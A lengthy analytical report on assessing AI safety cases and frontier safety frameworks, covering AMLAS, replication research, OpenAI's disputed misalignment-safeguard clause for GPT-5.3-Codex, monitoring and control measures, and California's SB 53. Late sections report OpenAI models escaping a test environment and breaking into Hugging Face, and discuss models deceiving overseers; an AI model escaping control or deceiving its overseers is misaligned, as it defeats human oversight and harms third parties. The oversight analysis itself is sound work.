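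A team can deal with every entry on a list and still miss a problem that isn't on it. Zeller and Schnitzer say that such lists are not presented as complete, and recommend adding concerns specific to the system. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that something may get lost when a team breaks a concern into goals, so the team could meet every goal without fully dealing with the concern. They also say that the method doesn't estimate how likely the system is to cause harm, and that it should be only one part of a safety case.

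The list's main benefit is making some gaps easy to see. A reader of the safe.trAIn paper can find the four unresolved concerns in a few minutes, whereas finding SMIRK's problems takes a lot of arithmetic.

### The independent assessor

In safe.trAIn's process, the train goes into operation only after an independent assessment of its safety case. Zeller and Schnitzer mention that the project created an example safety case and had it assessed, but they don't say who assessed it or what the assessment found. An outside assessor has less reason to overlook a gap, but that only helps if they read the case.

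That happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft with no AI in it. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, examined the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

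Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems presented its part of the work as finished although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". He found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading the BAE Systems reports or otherwise checking the work properly, and the project team accepted it too. In Haddon-Cave's view, a careful safety case would have revealed the design flaws that led to the fire.

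He blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look for hazards, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. An AI developer whose model has excellent test scores could easily make the same mistake.

Anyone who had opened the reports and counted the unresolved hazards would have known that the work was unfinished. An assessor of an AI safety case can start with the same count. In the published hospital case, every lowest-level claim still needs evidence, and four of safe.trAIn's 22 concerns are unresolved. Unlike BAE Systems, both teams disclosed what they had left open.

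## Deciding how much help to take from the authors

A user who can't tell whether a data set is "sufficient" could ask one of the people who wrote AMLAS, which might save weeks but make the user's work somewhat less independent. The user can choose from roughly four levels of help.

| Level of help | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing beyond the document | No independence, but nobody corrects a misreading |
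| Written questions | Answers on the points that the user knows are unclear | Little, if the user publishes the exchange |
| Workshop | A chance for the authors to notice mistakes that the user didn't ask about | Readers can't trace the authors' influence unless somebody keeps a record |
| Authors on the team | The authors' judgement on any decision | The project can't show whether the text is enough, and the authors partly assess their own work |

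How much the lost independence matters depends on who is asking for help and who is giving it. A company that only wants a sound safety case for its warehouse robot doesn't need to test AMLAS, and York has no stake in the robot. Frontier safety frameworks are different because the AI developer under review writes them. Anyone who asks the developer what a rule means, as METR can in its exchanges with Anthropic, is asking the party that would gain most from a lenient reading.

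### Laser builders who had only the papers

Much of the case for personal help goes back to a study of physicists. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to copy the TEA laser, a Canadian invention. It was a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when others had managed only about half that. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

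The laser was a small project, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Many failed after the first visit and had to ask again.

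In Physics Today's *Q&A* interview, Collins gives an example of what they missed. A builder with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen the capacitor in a metal frame, close to the electrode.

It also mattered whom the builders asked. Collins twice heard of people who failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. This suggests that a consultant who knows the AMLAS guidance well but has never used it to write a safety case may not be much help.

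Even the experts could be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the laser electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed the shape roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

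There are two reasons not to apply the laser result directly to AMLAS. First, some of the missing knowledge was secret. A colleague of the laser's inventors told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. This should be a smaller problem with AMLAS, because York wants people to use it. Second, Collins chose a new, experimental field where he expected unwritten skill to be unusually easy to see. Even there, he does not claim that building the laser from the literature was impossible.

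AMLAS users also have a harder time than the laser builders in knowing when they need help. The builders knew to go back for help when their laser didn't work. A team that has misread AMLAS can still produce every artefact and believe that it has succeeded. The team can't use written questions to find a mistake it doesn't suspect, but an author who reads a draft might notice it.

### Knowledge that somebody could have written down

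Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, counts as tacit knowledge both what nobody can set out in words, formulae or diagrams and what nobody has set out yet. The difference is important for a methodology because its authors can add the second kind to the document.

The study is about measuring how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it starts vibrating. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory could match them until 1999, when a Glasgow team did so while working with a Moscow physicist. They learned from watching him to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread. A Russian book already contained a diagram of this, but Collins points out that a reader could easily have taken it for a rough sketch and ignored the length.

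Collins sorts tacit knowledge into five categories. Four of them are useful here, and the AMLAS column below suggests what each might correspond to.

| Category | Example from the sapphire work | Possible AMLAS counterpart | Could the authors write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed: experts keep it back, or a journal has no room for it | How good a vacuum to use in trial runs | How a manufacturer chose between candidate models | Yes, if they are willing |
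| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't think to mention it and the learner doesn't think to ask | How short to make the thread | Whether a detection rate is a share of pedestrians or of all images | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Ostensive: the learner has to see or feel it | How much grease to put on the thread | Whether a set of foggy images is hard enough | Only roughly |
| Unrecognised: the expert does it without knowing that it matters | Some of the skill in choosing and clamping the thread | Nobody can name one yet | Not until somebody recognises it |

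The fifth category covers abilities that people can't explain at all, such as forming grammatical sentences in their own language. Collins found that these abilities played no major part in the sapphire case.

The grease shows how limited written instructions can be. The Glasgow physicists could tell by looking at the band of grease on the crystal that there was slightly too little, but they couldn't state the right amount. A tester who judges foggy images by eye may be in the same position. By contrast, one extra sentence in the AMLAS guidance would probably have prevented the denominator problem in SMIRK's detection rate.

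In cancer biology papers, many of the gaps seem small enough to fill with one sentence each. Errington, Denis and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, as they describe in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021). They could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original authors for clarification. The papers left out details such as how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse and on which days they took measurements.

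The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or didn't answer. A team that plans to email the authors whenever it gets stuck should allow for getting no reply.

### Experiments on the value of advice

Collins could not control which laboratories received help, so the ones that got it may have been better in other ways. In a randomised test called Many Labs 4, the psychologists Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff recruited 21 US laboratories to repeat one experiment. The original had found that Americans who had just reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The organisers wanted a well-supported finding that still seemed to need "tricks of the trade".

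About half of the laboratories, chosen at random, designed their own version from the published method and were not allowed to seek expert advice. The others followed a procedure that included corrections and informal tips from several of the original authors. If unwritten know-how mattered, the advised laboratories should have found a larger effect.

Neither group found one. The laboratories tested more than 2,200 people in all. *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies* (Lakens, 2022) gives the result from the journal version, in which 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories remained after applying one of its rules for excluding data. The overall effect was g = 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), where g is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The best estimate is therefore very small, and the interval includes zero, so the data are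 compatible with no effect.

Klein and colleagues call this "the worst possible outcome" for their question. If a method can't produce an effect, a laboratory will fail to find it with or without the original author's advice. The result is therefore evidence against the original finding but provides almost no evidence about the value of advice. The advised laboratories also didn't have all the conditions their advisers wanted. They collected data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one original author said they would not have run the study then.

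*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested formal expert review on ten findings from an earlier replication project. The original authors had raised concerns about the design of each replication before it began. Only one of the ten replications had produced a statistically significant effect, and critics blamed the designs. Ebersole and colleagues therefore revised all ten designs, put them through peer review (often by the original researchers), and ran the old and new versions with 13,955 participants in total.

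The revisions made almost no difference on average. Effects are given as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median effect was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones. The average benefit of the revisions was 0.002 in one planned analysis and 0.014 in the other, and both confidence intervals include zero. For one finding, the revised design produced a significantly larger effect than the old one, but for another the effect was significantly different in the wrong direction.

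This is fairly good evidence that poor designs did not cause these ten failures. It is much weaker evidence about help in general, for two reasons that Ebersole and colleagues give. First, several of the findings may be false, in which case no expertise could have made them replicate. Second, the old designs already had the original materials and some informal review, so the study compared careful work with and without formal review. A team with only the AMLAS document would start with much less help than the old designs had.

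A better test would use something that experts can reliably do. In the Center for Open Science's press release *Replications of replications* (2020), Hans IJzerman, one of the project's researchers, proposes follow-up work of this kind on findings that are "known to be replicable but have complex methodologies".

### When machine-learning authors reply

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) comes closer to that, because many of the results were reproducible. Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (64%). Success generally meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims.

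He contacted the authors of 50 papers with questions. The results are striking.

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff asked and an author replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Raff asked and nobody replied | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| No contact | 205 | 139 (68%) |

The last row is the totals minus the contacted papers. Raff reproduced two thirds of these papers without any help from their authors, which is a useful contrast to the laser study. He had lecture notes and other material for some well-known methods, so not all of these reproductions were strictly document-only.

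The gap between 85% and 4% probably overstates how much a reply helps. Authors who answer emails may also write more carefully or have sounder results. Raff suggests that getting a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. He presumably wrote mainly about papers that were giving him trouble, which would explain why he reproduced a much smaller share of the papers whose authors didn't reply than of the papers he never asked about. He also did all the reproductions himself. To isolate the effect of help, someone would have to take a set of difficult papers and choose at random which authors to contact.

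Still, an 81-point gap is large, and the answers probably contributed to it, since Raff often asked for the details he thought were missing.

### Vague instructions or missing skill

If the authors' answers help, the authors might be supplying skill or only filling gaps in a badly written document. The difference matters for AMLAS because York could fix a vague document with a new edition, but could pass on skill only by training people.

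Raff's other results favour vague writing as the explanation for failed attempts. He reproduced 72% of the papers that fully specified their hyper-parameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as how quickly the model learns) and 38% of those that didn't. He recalls that attempts failed mostly because of problems such as ambiguous notation and missing steps, but he didn't record the reasons at the time. The hyper-parameter figures also show only a correlation, since careful researchers may both report their settings and get more reliable results.

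Raff reproduced 40% of the papers that outlined their method as a list of terse, high-level steps, against 73% of the papers with no such outline. He thinks the papers without an outline explained the method well in some other way. This should interest anyone who writes a staged methodology, because a list of steps can look complete while leaving out what the reader needs to carry out each one.

The failed go-betweens in the laser study are better evidence for skill, because they apparently had the information and still couldn't pass on the ability. Collins mentions only two such attempts, though, in a footnote. The cancer project offers a further hint, since 67% of its protocols needed changes once laboratory work began, even though experts had reviewed them. But cells and mice vary, so the changes may have had little to do with skill.

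None of the AMLAS applications described so far compared teams with and without help. A trial that did so could also separate the two explanations if it had three groups, with teams assigned at random:

1. Teams with the current text.
2. Teams with the same text plus the authors' written answers to questions from earlier users.
3. Teams with the text and those answers that can also talk to the authors and show them drafts.

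If the second group did as well as the third and better than the first, the problem would be vague text. If only the third did well, the authors would be contributing something missing from their written answers. That would most likely be skill, but they could also be filling a gap that no earlier user had noticed, so the organisers would need to write down the new advice and test it with new teams.

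The Many Labs projects show what else such a trial would need. The AMLAS authors would first have to do the task well themselves, because the trial would be uninformative if all three groups failed. The organisers would also need a way to recognise success. They could plant known faults in the project files, such as a test that is looser than the requirement it checks, and count how many each team finds. SMIRK took two years, so a realistic trial would probably cover only one of AMLAS's six stages.

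### What the authors' involvement costs

Research on tools for predicting violence suggests how much independence could be lost. Psychiatrists and prison staff use these tools to score how likely somebody is to offend. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) combined studies of nine common tools and compared the studies co-written by a tool's designer with independent studies.

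They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a tool flags a person who goes on to offend with the odds that it flags one who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool flags half of the people who don't go on to offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it flags 86% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means it flags about 75%.

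The designers may have been biased, or they may have used their own tools better. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a later review, notes that a developer's involvement often reflects real expertise but may inflate the results. A comparison of AMLAS safety cases would have the same problem. If those with York's help looked better, readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from correct use of the method and how much from its authors' favourable view of it. A team should at least disclose the help. Singh and colleagues found 25 studies with a tool's designer or translator among the authors, and none contained a conflict-of-interest statement saying so.

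Personal contact can also change what people are willing to believe. The Glasgow physicists became convinced of the Moscow results after a few days in Russia, although they had not seen a single high measurement there. They stayed confident through months of failure. They once spent three weeks on a crystal their visitor had left with them before he checked his notebooks and told them it was not as good as he had said. When Collins asked the team's leader why they still trusted the visitor, the leader said that after working with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't".

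Their trust was justified, and without it they might have given up too early. The same attitude would be dangerous in an assessor, who would keep believing a safety claim after repeatedly failing to confirm it, because the people making it seemed careful and competent.

### Taking help without losing the evidence

A team with a real product should usually accept help, because struggling with an ambiguous sentence does nothing for the people who will share a road or a hospital with the system. An evaluator who wants to know whether the AMLAS text is good enough on its own should refuse help until the work is finished, then show that work to the authors to find out what went wrong.

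Most teams could get some of both benefits by asking the authors for help only after a first attempt. For each stage, the team would write down how it understands the instructions and produce a draft from the text alone. It would then send the authors its questions or bring the draft to a workshop, and record what it changed as a result. This would give the team evidence of how well the document works without help, as well as a better safety case. Readers would learn far more from SMIRK's workshop if the team had published even a page of such notes. The authors who advised on the safety case should not be the ones who make the final assessment of it.

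The authors could help in advance by reporting how hard the work was. Collins recommends this for difficult experiments. A paper might state that the first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes about seven attempts. An AMLAS case study could report how many times the team had to rewrite its safety requirements. A user on a fourth draft would then have some idea whether that is normal or a sign that they have misread the instructions.

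## Reading a frontier safety framework from its public text

A watchdog or regulator checking whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework usually starts with only the framework and whatever the developer has published about the model.

In February 2026, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project used OpenAI's public safety framework to accuse the company of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. They disagreed about a few lines in one public table.

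### Finding the rule and the evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To apply it, an outsider has to find the threshold, the evidence that a model crossed it, the safeguard that crossing it triggers, and any exceptions.

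A table gives the thresholds for three types of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each type has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

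An outsider depends for evidence on the system card, a report that OpenAI publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for three kinds of test. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. An attack counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The model scored 90% on exploiting flaws in web applications, compared with its predecessor's 87%, and matched its predecessor on a set of professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

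OpenAI had already made that decision and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", so The Midas Project could take it as settled that the rules for High models applied. An outsider could hardly have reached the decision from the scores alone, because the framework also relies on "holistic judgment".

For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the table lists security controls, safeguards against misuse, safeguards against misalignment, and contributions to better cyberdefence. The system card describes at length the misuse safeguards, which protect against malicious users. The dispute was only about the misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research.

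The exceptions are elsewhere in the document. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI defended the release using another column of the same table, not the exception for other developers' models.

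### One clause, two readings

The disputed clause requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". In the neighbouring risk column, OpenAI warns about models that could bypass its technical safeguards "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

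The two sides read the conditions differently:

- **Midas Project:** OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards if a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale.
- **OpenAI:** It must have them if both of those things are true and the model also has long-range autonomy.

For a model in large-scale internal use, this leaves four possible cases.

| High in cybersecurity? | Long-range autonomy? | Required on the Midas Project's reading? | Required on OpenAI's reading? |
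|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The readings differ only in the second row, where OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex. If the model did have long-range autonomy, it belonged in the first row, and OpenAI needed the safeguards on either reading.

The wording of the framework mostly favours the Midas Project. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so a reader would expect any condition about autonomy to appear there too. In a second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, the row for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. However, that column is headed "Potential response", which sounds less firm, and a reader might assume that the whole row is about autonomous models.

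A third table lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy belongs in the safeguards report, as a claim that OpenAI has to support with evidence. But OpenAI reads a lack of long-range autonomy as a reason not to need the safeguards at all.

OpenAI's reading makes more sense as an account of the rule's purpose. The table gives two main risks for a High cybersecurity model. Attackers could use the model, which the misuse safeguards address, or the model could escape OpenAI's controls. The table mentions autonomy in describing the second risk. OpenAI calls the safeguards in the table "guidelines", and its process for selecting safeguards starts by identifying how the harm could occur in a particular deployment. If a model can't act alone for long, OpenAI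 could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need safeguards against the second risk.

The Midas Project's reading is stronger for someone who has only the document. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, summarised the rule in much the same way in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. In that summary, a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy.

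In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that autonomy made no difference. It said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, who thought OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. Calvin said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion. Gallagher's article presents the Midas Project's own work, so it gives one side's account.

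The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. OpenAI had time to do this. In its November 2025 system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, it already expected its models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future".

### Why the autonomy tests matter

OpenAI's reading requires measuring a model's autonomy to know whether the rule applies, while the Midas Project's does not. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It used related tests as proxies and names one of them, TerminalBench, in which a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line.

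A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. An outsider can't check that claim without knowing what score would have counted as autonomy. The Midas Project doubted the claim because OpenAI's previous, less capable model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

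The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security company. But testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that its network attack results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had this capability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

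The two definitions overlap as well. The ability to automate an entire cyber operation against a reasonably hardened target is enough to make a model High, and OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex has this ability. A model that has it would come close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy, whose example is a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI may have had a longer or more difficult attack in mind, since the autonomy definition includes tricking people when necessary, but the system card doesn't explain the difference.

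Later experience gives another reason for caution about proxies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access as a result. The failures show that tests before deployment can miss what a model does over a long run, though they don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because they involved a different model.

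OpenAI did have some protection in place. It had been monitoring models in internal use for five months, including all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, and believed the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions after they happened and could not stop them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's system card is strong evidence that the company fell short.

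### What California law adds

In California, frameworks were voluntary promises until January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

As Nolan reports, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

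A developer therefore writes much of the rule that the state later enforces against it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and change it when needed. He said this made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

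The fine is up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court might treat the GPT-5.3-Codex release as one violation or as many, and might or might not accept an intended meaning that OpenAI first explained on the day it published the system card.

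A developer can reduce this risk by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53. Its second tier for cyberattacks is almost identical to the High threshold, but it has no equivalent of the disputed clause. OpenAI instead promises to use "appropriate safety mitigations", which is as open-ended as the AMLAS requirement for "appropriate" measures.

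The new document does contain some firmer commitments. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it will publish a log of material changes within 30 days of an update. But a watchdog repeating the February complaint under this document would have no specific misalignment safeguard to cite. OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the more detailed promises still exist, but outside the document it names for SB 53.

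Gallagher describes a similar division at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, less detailed framework to comply with the law, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remained voluntary. An outsider therefore has to check which document was legally binding on the day of a release before arguing about what it means.

### Precise wording and its limits

More precise wording would have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but developers can also argue about whether a precise rule applies. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, which said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model.

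Google's framework calls for new tests when a model gains "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the question was whether an update to its Deep Think mode was large enough to qualify. In February 2026, the updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more safety tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model, but an outsider can't confirm this from the public documents.

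Both disputes were about scope. A watchdog that finds a clear threshold should also look for the list of models, uses and updates the threshold covers.

### What happened after February

No published ruling appears to have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the promised rewording. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, still describes revising the *Preparedness Framework* as a plan.

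By then, events had made the disputed condition less important for OpenAI's newer models. In July two of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*) reports that they operated independently for days. Johnston said this was clearly long-range autonomy. If so, these models belong in the first row of the table, where both readings require misalignment safeguards.

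The attack also raised a harder question, whether the models had crossed the Critical threshold. This time OpenAI had not announced a classification, so outsiders had to compare news of the attack with the wording themselves. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws, "of all severity levels", in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
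- It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. A break-in at one company is also weak evidence about "many" systems. The second route looks easier to satisfy, though somebody would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was novel. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

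In August, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. To judge whether OpenAI followed this rule, a reader would have to know whether "might be Critical" triggers it and whether the controls OpenAI described count as "specified" safeguards. The rule does not explicitly require the safeguards to be working before development resumes.

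OpenAI now monitors all agentic uses of Astra for misalignment, including in training and evaluation, and the monitors can prompt a security team to interrupt risky activity. This is much closer than after-the-fact monitoring to what the Midas Project wanted for GPT-5.3-Codex.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack and the company's testing practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, plus any profits from the alleged violations.

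*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The court may have to decide what OpenAI's public safety statements committed it to, and it could do that without addressing the clause about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Scoring frameworks against criteria

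In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers from their public text. They applied 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

Each framework received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion, for 780 scores in all. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups of criteria, and another did it for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and an explanation for every score, so a developer or critic can challenge individual scores.

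The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write its framework. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. The benchmark is therefore demanding, but most developers could improve a lot by copying each other.

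A framework scores 0% for a practice it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and 25% for limited information. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will", because a reader can't use it to predict what a company will do or to show that the company broke a promise.

That rule can change how the developers rank. Google DeepMind scored 20%, just below Meta's 21%, partly because its framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorers, who also count research and reports on individual models, place Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

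### Weak practice or thin publication

A score measures only what a developer has promised in one document. Suppose a developer carries out four equally important practices well, but its framework mentions only one of them, in passing. It would score 10% on that practice and 0% on the other three, an average of 2.5%. Another developer that described all four in substantial detail could score 75% without doing any of them.

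Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have better practices than it publishes, and that it may also break its promises. For example, they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. They still defend giving low scores for practices a framework leaves out, because they chose practices they think developers should document publicly. That is a fair standard for a public commitment, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how safely a company works.

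For example, seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. Six of the twelve come from listed companies or their subsidiaries, so at least one of those seven must too, and companies of that size nearly always have internal auditors. Because the framework doesn't mention them, a reader can't tell whether those auditors ever look at AI risk.

For other criteria, publishing little is itself a weakness. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. A company might have an unpublished limit, but outsiders could not use it to judge a release and would not notice if the company raised it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

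The scores also don't measure whether the promises are good. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer can get a high score for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

A specific framework can earn a developer a better score and also expose it to more public criticism. OpenAI's framework scored nearly twice the median, but it contained a specific clause that the Midas Project could hold the company to. A developer that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards would have scored lower and been much harder to accuse of breaking its promise. Because SB 53 can penalise broken promises, developers have a reason to make them vaguer. A regulator that sees a developer's score fall should therefore check whether its lawyers have rewritten the framework before concluding that its safety work has got worse.

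A reader can get more from the study by separating the zeros from the low scores above zero. A score of 10% or 25% usually comes with a quotation, so the reader can judge how vague the promise is. The reader can ask the developer about a zero, but only someone with access to non-public records can check the answer.

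## Auditing a developer with inside access

Some developers let outsiders see the records behind their published promises, and the two sides then have to agree on what the outsiders will judge. A procedural review checks whether the company carried out the steps it promised in its framework, while a substantive review checks whether its conclusions about risk and safeguards are right. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began in October 2025, are substantive. They are probably the best public record of what an outsider can learn this way.

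### Checking the steps or the conclusion

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has committed the company to outside reviews that focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If a framework requires a company to assess whether a new model could replace its junior researchers, for example, a procedural reviewer would check that the assessment was finished and had the right date and signatures. In early 2026, Anthropic's main evidence on this question was a survey of 16 employees. An assessment based on that survey could easily pass a procedural review, but METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

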